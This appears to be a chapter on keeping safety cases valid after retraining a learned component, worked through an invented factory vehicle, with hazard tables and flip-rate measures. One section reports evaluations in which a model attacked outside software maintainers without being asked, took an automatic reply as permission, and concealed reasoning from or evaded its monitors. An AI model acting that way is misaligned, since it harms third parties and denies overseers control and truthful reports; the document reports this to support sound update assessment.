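
### Following links through the safety argument

Standards and regulations have long required operators to keep their safety cases up to date, but with little advice on how to do it. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, offer a procedure for safety cases drawn as trees in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Boxes at the side of a claim hold its context, such as the operating limits within which it is meant to be true, and its assumptions. The procedure has five steps:

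1. Recognise that something has challenged the safety case, such as a design change, a new regulation or a failure in service.
2. Find the boxes in the diagram that the challenge directly concerns.
3. Follow the links from those boxes to everything the challenge might damage.
4. Decide on a repair, and check whether the repair would damage anything else.
5. Restore the argument from the highest damaged claim downwards.

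The third step follows fixed rules. If a piece of evidence is in doubt, so is every claim that depends on it, directly or through other claims. Doubt about a context box extends to the claim beside it and everything beneath that claim, because lower claims inherit the context of higher ones. In the factory's safety case, "the vehicle operates on the day shift" is a context box near the top of the tree, so crossing it out casts doubt on almost the entire argument, including the brake trials.

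The rules are deliberately pessimistic. They list possible damage, and an engineer decides whether each item is actually damaged. Kelly and McDermid suggest that engineers write their reasons into the diagram whenever they decide an item is unaffected, because a wrong decision can hide the consequences of a change.

Kelly and McDermid's main example is a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. One claim is that it responds in under 5 seconds, supported by a calculated worst case of 2.7 seconds and a measured worst case of 2.4 seconds. Then someone finds a flaw in the tool that produced the calculation. The measurement still supports the claim by a wide margin, so the engineers could accept a weaker argument for a while. Kelly and McDermid think it is probably best to repeat the calculation with a corrected tool. If the new answer is 2.9 seconds, the engineers update the supporting claim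 that gave the old figure, and the 5-second claim stands.

The reactor's safety case survived because its two kinds of evidence came from different sources. In contrast, a miss rate on test images, a replay of recorded drives and a simulator study all describe one set of weights, so retraining puts them out of date together, even though they may look independent.

Kelly and McDermid built the procedure into a software tool called SAM and found tool support vital for anything beyond trivial examples. They support the method with worked examples and their own experience, but report no trial of whether engineers who use it overlook less. They acknowledge that a GSN diagram doesn't show when one piece of evidence depends on another. For example, if an analysis of component failures changes, a fault tree calculated from it changes too, and the engineers have to know this before they start.

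Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, propose a way to catch such dependencies automatically. Each piece of evidence carries an input manifest, a list of the items that went into it, with the version of each:

*m* = {(*a*₁, *v*₁), (*a*₂, *v*₂), …, (*a*ₙ, *v*ₙ)}.

The evidence is out of date if any item *a*ᵢ now exists in a version later than *v*ᵢ. The build tool *make* has long used the same principle to rebuild only the files whose inputs have changed. If the manifests also cover the inputs of the inputs, a search can follow the dependencies from a component's life test through the failure analysis to the fault tree. The proposal is two pages long, and Jaradat and Graydon had not implemented or evaluated it at the time.

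For the factory vehicle, the manifest for the daytime miss rate might be {weights 1, test images 3, scoring script 2}. Once weights 2 exist, a program can flag the result. The safety case also contains a count of how many people enter the vehicle's path per hour. Nobody used the network to make that count, so its manifest contains no weights and the program does not flag it, even though nobody counted people at night. The engineers can fix this by treating the description of the operating conditions as a versioned input, like any other file.

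### Changes in the data and on the factory floor

*Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (Carlan, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2022) deals with changes in the input space, the range of inputs that a learned component has to handle, and concentrates on arguments that the data used to develop the component are sufficient. Its partly automated method analyses, qualitatively and quantitatively, how a change affects items such as datasets and performance requirements, and recommends to safety engineers how to deal with the effects. Carlan and colleagues implemented the method in FASTEN, a software environment for safety engineering, and demonstrated it on a pedestrian detector for automated driving.

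Such a check is worth making before any test. Suppose the factory requires at least 1,000 training images of people within five metres for each level of lighting. Adding "night" to the input space creates a new level, and the change record lists only 40 such images taken at night. The engineers then know that their argument for sufficient data has failed, however well the new version scores in tests.

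Changes on the floor can also undermine assumptions unrelated to images. Cheng and colleagues tag every assumption and piece of evidence with terms such as "braking distance" or "rear agent" and store them in a database. On the night shift the carriers travel in convoys, so the engineers search for "rear agent". They find the assumption about following distances that underlies the claim that false alarms are harmless. Because this assumption is written as a formula, a program can sometimes test it with the new distances. A testing tool or an engineer determines the status of other assumptions and evidence.

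Cheng and colleagues rank the repairs by difficulty. If every item of evidence is still valid, the engineers only update the stored values. If some items are not, they try to make them valid again, for instance by collecting more data. If the safety argument no longer fits the system at all, people have to rework it, for example when a network that draws boxes around objects is replaced by one that labels every pixel.

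They built a research prototype to check the concept, and it shows invalid evidence in red on a diagram of the safety case. They concede in a footnote that the argument may have gaps, so engineers may need to repeat some tests even when every item still counts as valid. This caveat is serious for a retrained network because a search finds only the connections that someone thought to tag.

### How much assurance carries over

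A safety case can be laid out so that retraining changes little of it. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) presents a layout that uses explicit formulas to connect a detector's error rates to the probability of a crash. Only the lowest-level claims, which are about the error rates, depend directly on the detector. After retraining, engineers run the new version on the same test sets, put the new error rates into the formulas and recompute the higher-level claims.

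Their case study is a car that approaches a stopped vehicle and looks for it with a laser scanner. Physics and simulation showed that the detector has to miss the vehicle in at least 14 images before a crash can follow, and an approach lasts at most 55 images. If *p* is the chance of a miss in one image, the chance of a dangerous approach is at most

*P* = Σ C(55, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 14 to 55,

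where C(55, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* images out of 55. In tests the detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary images and in 4.5% of 67 images of crowded scenes. To allow for sampling error, Salay and colleagues used upper bounds of 6.7% and 11.0%. These give chances of about 1 in 87,000 for an ordinary approach and 1 in 490 for a crowded one. Crowded scenes make up only about 4% of the total but account for almost nine-tenths of the calculated danger, and the reason is the small number of test images, since the detector actually did slightly better there. Engineers who retrained this detector would gain more from testing it on further crowded scenes than from a small improvement in its average.

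The saving depends on the formula's assumption that misses in successive images are independent, and retraining can break that assumption. Salay and colleagues concede that it is wrong for unusual cars, which a detector may miss every time. If the miss rate stayed at 6.7% but all the misses fell on cars that the detector never detects, about 1 approach in 15 would be dangerous instead of 1 in 87,000. A new version can have the same error rate as the old one but a different distribution of errors, so the engineers have to recheck the formula as well as the numbers that go into it.

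In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues propose a principled way to keep parts of a safety case when a model is retrained. They start from AMLAS, their method for building a safety case for a machine learning model, which covers scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Current practice would require engineers to repeat the whole process after any retraining. Under transfer assurance, engineers assess how far a change affects the safety case, record their reasoning, and then plan the retraining and the new assurance work together.

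Sometimes restricting use is enough, and the engineers don't need to retrain the model. The factory, for example, could keep its vehicles off the night shift. Otherwise, the engineers can look for a way to retrain that keeps more of the existing safety evidence valid. They might freeze some of the network's layers and train only the rest, in which case they might not need to repeat the checks on the frozen layers or on the old data.

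The argument is convincing for data. If the engineers audited the labels of the daytime images last year, that audit still holds for the 39,500 unchanged images, and they only have to check the 5,000 new images and the 300 with new labels. Freezing layers saves much less work, because the signal still passes through the retrained layers before it becomes an output, so earlier test results for the complete network are no longer valid. Picardi and colleagues illustrate their concept with examples but report no experiment, and they say they do not yet have a strategy for assuring incrementally trained models in part.

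### Ten pieces of evidence for the factory vehicle

The factory's engineers now go through the old safety case and label each piece of evidence. Evidence "still holds" if they can cite the old result unchanged. They mark a test "rerun" if its method still suits the purpose but its result describes the old version. They mark evidence "replace" if the old method would no longer show what they need to know.

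| Evidence | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the vehicle stops within 2 m at full speed and load | Still holds | Brakes, speed, load and floor are the same at night |
| Tests of the braking software with made-up detections as input | Still holds | The code is unchanged and the tests never used the network |
| Tests of the bumper that cuts the power on contact | Still holds | The bumper works without the camera |
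| Processing time per image | Rerun | The filtering step takes longer if the new version proposes more candidates |
| Share of people missed in daytime test images | Rerun | The images are still suitable, but the old weights produced the result |
| False alarms per hour on recorded daytime drives | Rerun | The recordings are still suitable, but the old weights produced the alarms |
| Replayed drives in which waiting for a second detection delays braking by at most 0.1 s | Rerun | The delay depends on how steadily the network detects a person |
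| Report that the training data cover the operating conditions | Replace | The report considers only the day shift |
| Count of people entering the vehicle's path per hour | Replace | Observers counted only on the day shift |
| Test that the camera gives usable images down to 200 lux | Replace | Night lighting is 50 lux |

Each "still holds" decision depends on a fact that someone has to check. If cleaners wash the floor at night, the vehicle may need more than two metres to stop, and the braking trials move to "replace". If the floor stays dry, the engineers should write "floor dry at night, confirmed with the shift manager" next to the decision so that a later reviewer can see the reason for it.

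The engineers still have to run all the tests of the network's behaviour, but the analysis shows them which tests need a new design and saves them work on the brakes, the bumper and the ordinary software. They also have to look beyond the table, because it covers only evidence that already exists. None of its ten items measures how often the network misses people at night, since the old safety case didn't need that figure. The engineers need a new set of night test images with plenty of people close to the vehicle, and have to consider whether the night shift brings hazards that the old analysis left out.

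### Unchanged code and leaked test images

The replayed drives are the item a reviewer is most likely to misclassify. The braking software ignores a detection until the next image confirms it, so that the vehicle doesn't brake for a flicker. Nobody has edited this software, so a reviewer who compares the two releases finds no difference and carries over all the evidence filed under it, including the replayed drives.

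The camera takes ten images a second. Once the old version had detected a person, it almost always did so again in the next image, so the vehicle braked 0.1 seconds after the first detection. Suppose the new version detects a person under a dim lamp in the first, third, fifth and sixth images but misses them in the second and fourth. The vehicle now brakes after two detections in a row in the fifth and sixth images, 0.5 seconds after the first detection. At 1.5 metres per second, it travels 0.6 metres further before it begins to brake, although the braking software works exactly as its tests showed. Engineers can catch this mistake by checking which inputs produced a result, as in Jaradat and Graydon's manifests, but not by checking which files have changed.

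The rerun tests can also be unreliable if test images have entered the training set. This happens easily when a team enlarges its training data by pooling every labelled image it has. The network may then partly memorize the answers, and its score on those images is a poor measure of how it will handle new ones.

Only the new version benefits from such a leak, so it can appear safer than the old version when it is not. Suppose the old version misses 4.7% of the people in the test images. The new version misses 5.0% of the people in images it has never seen, but a tenth of the test images were in its training set and it makes no mistakes on those. Its measured miss rate is 0.9 × 5.0% = 4.5%, so the engineers wrongly conclude that it is slightly safer than the old version. If they instead pool all the images and split them again into training and test sets, the new test set will include some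 images that the old version trained on, which may lower the old version's measured miss rate too.

A program can find exact copies by computing a short fingerprint of every file and looking for fingerprints that occur in both the training and test sets. This method does not find near-copies. The factory's night images come from video, and two frames taken a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene but have different fingerprints. The engineers should therefore assign whole recordings, or whole nights, either to training or to testing. If they discover a leak after training, they can remove the affected images from the test for both versions, provided enough images of people at close range remain. Otherwise, they have to collect new test images or train the new version again without the leaked images.

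## Redoing the hazard analysis for the new version

The factory's old tests measure the harms its engineers had in mind when they wrote the old safety case. Rerunning them shows whether those harms have become more or less frequent, but it cannot reveal a harm that the old version never caused, because nobody wrote a test for it. So before testing the new version, the engineers return to the hazard analysis and look for dangerous states that the update could make possible.

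### Failures of parts and failures of control

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list every component, the ways it can fail and the effect of each failure on the system. Many teams then rate each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the ratings to decide what to fix first. For the camera network, a missed person might be rated 9, 3 and 4, giving a product of 108.

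Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works well for the brakes, the camera and the cables. It helps less with a retrained network, because the table's row for failing to detect a person stays the same and only its frequency rating changes. FMEA also starts from failures, so it can miss hazards that arise when every part works as specified.

Thomas (2019) divides system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) into four steps. Engineers first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Next, they draw the control structure, which shows who or what commands each part of the system and what feedback they receive. They then identify the commands that would be unsafe, and finally write scenarios that explain how each could occur. The method's main guide, the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), has an appendix on why analysing complex, computer-based systems part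 by part does not work.

Every controller in the drawing acts on a process model, which is its picture of the thing it controls. Thomas (2013) observes that accidents often occur when the process model is wrong. Retraining changes the network's process model of the corridor, but it can also make other controllers' process models out of date. Workers have learned when the vehicle stops for them under the old version, and the braking software has fixed thresholds that suit the old version's scores. An analysis of the network alone would miss both problems.

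### Four ways a brake command can be unsafe

STPA has four kinds of unsafe control action. For the factory vehicle's brakes, and the planned move to the night shift, they look like this:

| Kind | On the factory floor | What the update could change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives a command that safety requires | The vehicle does not brake for a person in its path | Night scenes are new, and the training set has lost 90 blurred images of people close to the camera |
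| The command itself creates a hazard | The vehicle brakes for a shadow and the carrier behind runs into it | Lamps cast different shadows at night, and the carriers travel in convoys |
| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | The vehicle brakes when the person is already too close | Unsteady detection delays the second sighting that the braking software waits for |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The vehicle moves off while the person is still there, or blocks a fire exit | The network may lose people who crouch or stand very close |

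The second row is easy to overlook because stopping seems safe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that no response is safe in every situation, and that an immediate stop can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. In the factory, suppose an empty carrier needs 1.2 metres to stop from full speed and a loaded one needs 2 metres. If a loaded carrier follows an empty one and reacts 0.3 seconds late, it travels another 0.45 metres before braking, so it needs 1.25 metres more than the carrier ahead. In a convoy with one-metre gaps, the two collide.

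The fourth row shows how a test can measure the wrong thing. Suppose the braking software releases the brakes once the network has detected no person for one second, which is ten images. The old version never missed a nearby person for more than 0.6 seconds at a time. The new version fails for 1.2 seconds to detect a worker crouching at the bumper, and the vehicle moves off. The brakes release because the twelve misses are consecutive, but twelve misses barely change the miss rate across thousands of test images.

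Replaying old recordings would reveal the twelve misses but not the collision. The old version kept the vehicle still at that moment, so the recording shows the scene from a stationary camera and contains no images of what the new version would have driven into. The engineers need a simulator or a trial with a dummy to see the consequence.

STPA gives no probabilities, and its results depend on who does the analysis. A team that forgets to draw the carrier following behind will miss the convoy hazard, which is a good reason to include someone from the night shift.

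### Unchanged software in new conditions

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. Its inertial reference system, which tracks the rocket's position and movement, ran software from Ariane 4. The software converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit one, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the value overflowed and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier.

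The official inquiry board found that the calculation served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. The developers had protected only four of seven such variables against overflow, partly to limit the load on the processor. The unit's specification did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, and nobody had tested the unit on a simulation of it. Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat, in *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases*, use the accident as an example of a change whose effects nobody traced far enough. The developers apparently assumed that code that had worked on Ariane 4 would suit Ariane 5, and concentrated on more complex parts.

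The factory could repeat this mistake without editing any of its ordinary software. Suppose the braking software reads at most 20 candidate detections per image, from left to right. The old version never proposed more than 12. At night the new version proposes 30, most of them reflections, and the software drops the last ten, including a person on the right. Engineers can look for such cases by listing every value the network passes to other software and the range that software can handle. They then record the ranges the new version produces, both by day and at night.

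### Enlarged authority

The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. In Boeing's first design, MCAS could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and two different measurements were needed to trigger it. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and stopped requiring one of the two measurements. A single faulty sensor could now trigger it repeatedly. This happened on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

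In their final report on the Lion Air crash, Indonesia's accident investigators listed the reliance on one sensor as a contributing factor and found that Boeing had made wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond to a malfunction. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested unintended activation in a simulator without the other cockpit warnings that a faulty sensor would set off. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the 2016 change, and that key certification engineers said they had not known of it.

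MCAS was conventional software, but a retrained model can gain authority in the same way. When a model's scores improve, people are tempted to rely on it for more. The factory's manager might raise the speed limit from 1.5 to 2 metres per second because the new version detects people further away. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a braking distance of 2 metres would increase to about 3.6, and a collision would do more damage. Someone else might drop the requirement for a second detection. The old severity ratings were based on the old speed and safeguards, so the engineers have to treat either decision as a separate change with its own hazard analysis.

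### People who learned the old version's errors

Workers on the floor have spent a year with the old version. They may know that it stops reliably at the packing station but often fails to detect people by the dim racks, so they step out in front of it at the station and keep clear of it by the racks. If the new version detects people by the racks but misses some at the packing station, its average performance can improve while the floor becomes more dangerous.

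*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied this effect in an online game. Paid participants sorted 150 objects into defective and not defective with the help of an AI adviser called Marvin. For each object, they could accept Marvin's answer or compute the correct one themselves. They earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 16 for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for computing it themselves. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer also earned nothing on average. To profit, players had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, for instance all blue squares.

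After the 75th object, the researchers updated Marvin to 85% accuracy. The errors kept their old pattern for one group of teams. The update only removed errors for a second group, so Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, for example. It also introduced errors for a third group, on objects that Marvin had previously got right. These teams did worse than teams whose Marvin was never updated. Updates without new errors improved the results.

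The payments explain why. A player who knows the old error pattern perfectly earns 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object. Let *ε* be the share of all objects on which the update introduces errors where she trusts Marvin. Until she notices, she earns

3.2 − 20*ε* cents per object.

If the new version is wrong 15% of the time and all of those errors fall on objects where she trusts it, her earnings drop to 0.2 cents. Correcting the old errors earns her nothing at first, since she still handles those objects herself.

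The game was artificial, and nobody could become an expert at the task. Players also saw the result of every decision, which let them relearn quickly. A factory worker gets no such feedback and finds out that the vehicle no longer brakes for him at the packing station when it nearly hits him, so his misplaced trust could last much longer.

Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score:

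*C* = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right).

A score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors. For three high-stakes tasks, a simulated update replaced a classifier trained on 200 examples with one trained on 5,000. The new classifier always performed better overall, but the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest came from a model predicting deaths in hospital, which failed on 60% of the cases that its predecessor had got right. Most real updates add far less data, so they probably introduce fewer new errors than these scores suggest.

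During training, they also added a penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right, with a weight that developers can choose. A moderate weight made updates more compatible and reduced accuracy only slightly, while a heavy one reduced it noticeably. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tailors the penalty to each user's own experience, but the gains varied greatly between users. Many people on a factory floor encounter the same vehicle, so the engineers would do better to ask all of them where they rely on it to stop. Briefing the workers also helps, but Bansal and colleagues warn that frequent updates tire people out and that it is often impossible to summarize a model's changes in a way people can understand.

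### Components and vehicles set up for the old version

Software can depend on the old version's habits as well. Suppose the vehicle brakes for a score of 0.5 or more and slows to walking pace for a score between 0.3 and 0.5. The engineers compare the scores for 1,000 images of people in the vehicle's path:

| Score | Response | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | Brake | 900 | 940 |
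| 0.3 to 0.5 | Slow down | 80 | 10 |
| Below 0.3 | None | 20 | 50 |

The new version detects 94% of people at the braking threshold instead of 90%. However, its scores are more extreme, so fewer of the doubtful cases fall in the range that slows the vehicle, and the number of images that produce no response rises from 20 to 50. A test that counted only detections would show the improvement but miss this increase. Bansal and colleagues note that classifiers' confidence scores often do not match their actual chance of being right, so engineers cannot assume that a score of 0.4 means the same in both versions. They can set new thresholds for the new version, as long as they repeat the tests that depend on them.

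Replacing the vehicles' software gradually creates another hazard. In a two-lane corridor, a worker may see the nearer carrier stop for her and assume the other has detected her too. Two carriers running the same version usually detect the same people, but one running the old version and one running the new may miss different people. This hazard comes from churn and can arise regardless of which version is better.

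If a share *q* of the carriers runs the new version and carriers meet at random, the share of meetings between carriers on different versions is 2*q*(1 − *q*). This is 18% with a tenth of the fleet updated, peaks at 50% with half updated, and falls to zero once every carrier has the same version. The factory can limit these mixed meetings by updating all the carriers in one corridor together.

### New capabilities

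A more capable model can cause harms that its predecessor could not. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave an example in September 2026. It compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, before its public release, with the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models, when given difficult security exercises with a stated target, would attack outsiders, such as the maintainers of public software, without being asked to. Other AI models simulated the whole environment, so no real system was in reach. The researchers had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity. Most scenarios began with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed.

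Astra tried to put harmful code into an outside project, the most serious stage, in 29.2% of runs, and Sol did so in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never did. Some runs ended before the model could get that far, so longer runs might have produced higher rates. The main doubt is that Astra may have noticed its surroundings were simulated and behaved differently as a result, which Souly and colleagues think may explain some of the attacks.

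The researchers added one sentence to the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often made unsanctioned attacks. It stated that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Runs with unsanctioned attacks fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49, a large reduction that did not eliminate the hazard.

Another finding from these ten scenarios resembles the Ariane case, because an old component that was harmless with the older models had a new effect with Astra. The test software answered any question from a model with a standard message to proceed using its best judgement. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission, so they could not mistake the message for approval. Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs, and in 44% it treated the automatic message as permission.

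OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the opposite ranking, describing Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results can be true, because ordinary programming tasks give a model little reason to attack anyone, whereas AISI chose situations in which every legitimate attempt had failed. An assessor who relied on only one of these tests would approve the update based on OpenAI's average over ordinary work or reject it based on AISI's scenarios.

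The system card also reports that Astra is harder to monitor. It has more control over the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When researchers instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A monitor that worked well on Sol may therefore protect less well against Astra, even if Astra misbehaves less often.

How often a model attempts something harmful is only half of the risk:

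rate of harm = (rate of attempts) × (chance that an attempt succeeds).

When one factor is near zero in the old version, the other can be large without being noticed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test, reported by AISI in December 2026, on a simulated company network with strong defences. Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while Sol failed every time. The researchers had disabled the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. Even with these caveats, the difference between the models is striking. Evidence that Sol rarely did damage could reflect its limited ability as much as its restraint, and would not carry over to a more able model.

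AISI built its September test from past incidents, including one of its own that it had disclosed, in which AI agents in a routine security evaluation took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Testing a more capable version can therefore be hazardous in itself, so the hazard analysis should cover it. Past incidents are a good source of hazards to test for, but AISI says that detecting failures no earlier model has shown is an urgent and open technical question.

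### The hazard table

The factory's engineers now put their findings in a table. The measure is what they will count. They apply the non-inferiority margin after collecting all the results. The stop condition is a result that ends a trial immediately, even if the averages look good. The values are invented.

| Hazard | Measure | Margin | Stop condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No braking for a person within 5 m by day | Share of people missed in test images | 0.2 points above the old version | The network misses a person throughout an approach |
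| No braking for a person within 5 m at night | Share of people missed in test images | No comparison possible, so a ceiling of 5% | The vehicle touches a test dummy |
| Braking starts too late | Delay after first detection, in the slowest 1% of approaches | 0.1 s above the old version | One delay above 0.5 s |
| Brakes release too soon | Longest loss of a person within 2 m | 0.1 s above the old version's 0.6 s | One loss of 1 s or more |
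| Needless braking in a convoy | False alarms per hour at night | No comparison possible, so a ceiling of 0.5 | A gap between carriers below 0.3 m |
| Neither braking nor slowing | Share of people with a score below 0.3 | 0.5 points above the old version's 2% | A share above 4% in any corridor |
| Workers trust a stop that no longer comes | Negative flips at places where workers rely on the vehicle | Zero | One such miss in a floor trial |
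| One carrier stops and another does not | Disagreement between an old and a new carrier about the same person | 1 point above that between two old carriers | One disagreement over a dummy in both carriers' paths |
| The vehicle gains speed without a new analysis | Highest speed in the logs | Zero | One run above 1.5 m/s |

Two of the night hazards have ceilings because the old version never operated at night. Setting its night miss rate to zero would make the comparison too strict, and testing it at night just to get a poor figure to beat would make the comparison too lenient. For the other rows, the engineers still have to work out whether they can collect enough test cases to detect a loss as small as the margin.

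Each row also needs the name of someone who can halt the trial without asking the team that trained the model. The engineers date and sign the table before they look at any results for the new version. If a trial reveals an unforeseen hazard, they add a row and test again, without loosening the criteria in existing rows to let the new version pass.

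## Comparing the two versions case by case

After the hazard table is signed, the factory's engineers run both versions on the same scenes and look at where the results differ. In regression testing of ordinary software, programmers rerun every test that the previous release passed, and one new failure usually delays the release until they find and fix the cause.

That rule would block almost every retrained network, since even retraining on unchanged data causes some negative flips, and fixing one failure can cause others. Engineers can keep the strict rule for a short list of cases that no version may fail, such as a person lying across the vehicle's path in good light. For all other cases, they count the negative flips, identify the slices where these occur and look at the recordings.

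### Three ways to count negative flips

The factory's test set has 20,000 recorded scenes, each a few seconds long (the numbers are again invented). In 1,000 of them, a person is so close that the vehicle has to brake, and the vehicle fails if it doesn't brake. In the other 19,000, nobody is that close, and the vehicle fails if it brakes needlessly.

The usual measure comes from Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*:

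flip rate over all cases = negative flips / all cases.

If the old version was often wrong, this rate can be low simply because there were few right answers to lose. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, count only the cases that the old version got right:

flip rate over old successes = negative flips / cases the old version got right.

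A third measure, negative flip impact, is the share of the new version's errors that would not have occurred without the update. Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, define it as

negative flip impact = negative flips / all errors of the new version.

| | All scenes | Person close | Nobody close |
|---|---|---|---|
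| Scenes | 20,000 | 1,000 | 19,000 |
| Old version fails | 400 | 10 | 390 |
| New version fails | 300 | 25 | 275 |
| Positive flips | 200 | 5 | 195 |
| Negative flips | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Flip rate over all cases | 0.50% | 2.00% | 0.42% |
| Flip rate over old successes | 0.51% | 2.02% | 0.43% |
| Negative flip impact | 33% | 80% | 29% |

The new version fails in 1.5% of all scenes, down from 2.0%. But the gain comes entirely from 115 fewer cases of needless braking, and the vehicle now misses 15 more people at close range. The miss rate in those scenes has risen from 1.0% to 2.5%, well beyond the hazard table's daytime margin of 0.2 points. The engineers cannot tell from a flip count how sure they can be of such a rise, or how much worse a missed person is than a needless stop.

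The two flip rates are almost equal here because the old version rarely fails, but they differ widely when the old version fails often. In one of the updates that Sheng and Lu studied, the old model got 1,245 of 3,000 questions right, and the new one got 365 of those wrong. That is 12.2% of all cases or 29.3% of old successes, so a published flip rate means little unless its denominator is given. Bansal and colleagues' compatibility score is one minus the flip rate among old successes, which for the close-range scenes is 970/990, or 0.98.

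Negative flip impact is useful for explaining complaints, but it can mislead as a target. A new version that repaired all 400 old failures and added one new failure would have an impact of 100%, while a version that repaired none and added one would have an impact of 0.25%.

After counting, the engineers watch the 20 close-range scenes that flipped. If 14 of the scenes show someone crouching beside a rack, the engineers have found a specific weakness. If the scenes have nothing in common, random variation in training is a more likely cause, and the baseline runs on the old data can show how many such flips to expect.

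### Where the test cases come from

The test set should include recordings of past incidents, but these alone are a poor test of an update. Most incidents from the past year are cases that the old version failed, so the new version can only do as well or better on them. Negative flips, where the new version fails a case that the old one handled, come from scenes in which the old version braked correctly and nobody filed a report. The test set therefore also needs many ordinary scenes that the old version handled correctly.

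The engineers collect test scenes by going through the hazard table row by row, because a random sample would contain too few scenes for most rows. If one scene in 400 shows someone stepping out at the packing station, where workers rely on the vehicle to stop, a random sample of 20,000 contains only about 50 such scenes. The engineers therefore film more of them and measure performance on them as a separate slice. When they calculate an overall average, they have to weight each slice by how often it occurs on the floor, since the test set now overrepresents rare scenes.

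When a scene's result changes between versions, engineers can rebuild the scene in a simulator, let each version drive, and see whether the vehicle stops in time. They can also vary the scene, for example by moving a worker half a metre or dimming a lamp. If the new version still misses the worker in most variations, the problem is probably a real weakness. If a tiny shift restores the detection, the score was just below the threshold. Simulated images look different from camera images, so the engineers should first check that both versions respond to the simulated scene as they did to the original recording.

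Unlabelled recordings are the source of flips that takes the least work to use. A flip can only occur where the two versions give different outputs, so people only need to label those cases. Suppose both versions process 500,000 unlabelled scenes and disagree in 5,000. Since the only outputs are to brake or not to brake, exactly one version is right in each disagreement. If labelling shows 3,000 positive and 2,000 negative flips, the new version fails in 1,000 fewer scenes, and the engineers have labelled only 1% of the scenes to find this out. They still don't know how often both versions fail together. They also can't treat the 5,000 scenes as a typical sample later, because they chose them for the disagreement.

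### Answers that vary and graders that change

A chatbot usually picks each word at random from several likely ones, so the same version can answer a question well once and badly the next time. A case can therefore flip between two versions even when their underlying behavior is the same. Suppose two versions each refuse a dangerous request in 90% of attempts. If each answers once, the chance that the old one refuses and the new one complies is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%.

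Sheng and Lu avoid random variation by making each model always choose its most probable next word. Their results are repeatable, but users normally get varied answers, and a harmful answer that appears once in fifty attempts may never show up in such a test. Testers can instead ask each question many times and compare success rates. Sheng and Lu cite a 2026 paper in which Cacioli does this with the Reliable Change Index and argues that it is more reliable than counting flips from single answers. The index divides a change by the amount of variation expected from chance. If the old version refuses in 95% of attempts and the new one in 80%, the difference is about 1.5 standard errors with 20 attempts per version and 3.3 with 100. Because a reliable comparison can take many attempts, testers may want to reserve repetition for questions on which a wrong answer could hurt someone.

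A person or a model also has to judge whether each answer is acceptable. When there are thousands of answers, the grader is often another language model, which its developer may update between the two tests. Suppose the old version gave 40 harmful answers to 1,000 requests, and the grader caught 75% of them and recorded 30. The new version gave 50, but the updated grader caught only half and recorded 25, so the new version seems safer even though it gave more harmful answers.

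To prevent this, testers can store the old version's answers and have one fixed grader mark both sets together, in random order and without version names. They also need a human-marked sample to check that the grader is equally accurate on both versions' answers. A fixed grader still makes mistakes. If it wrongly rejects 3% of good answers at random, about 2.9% of the cases that both versions got right will appear as negative flips.

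### Six updates of open language models

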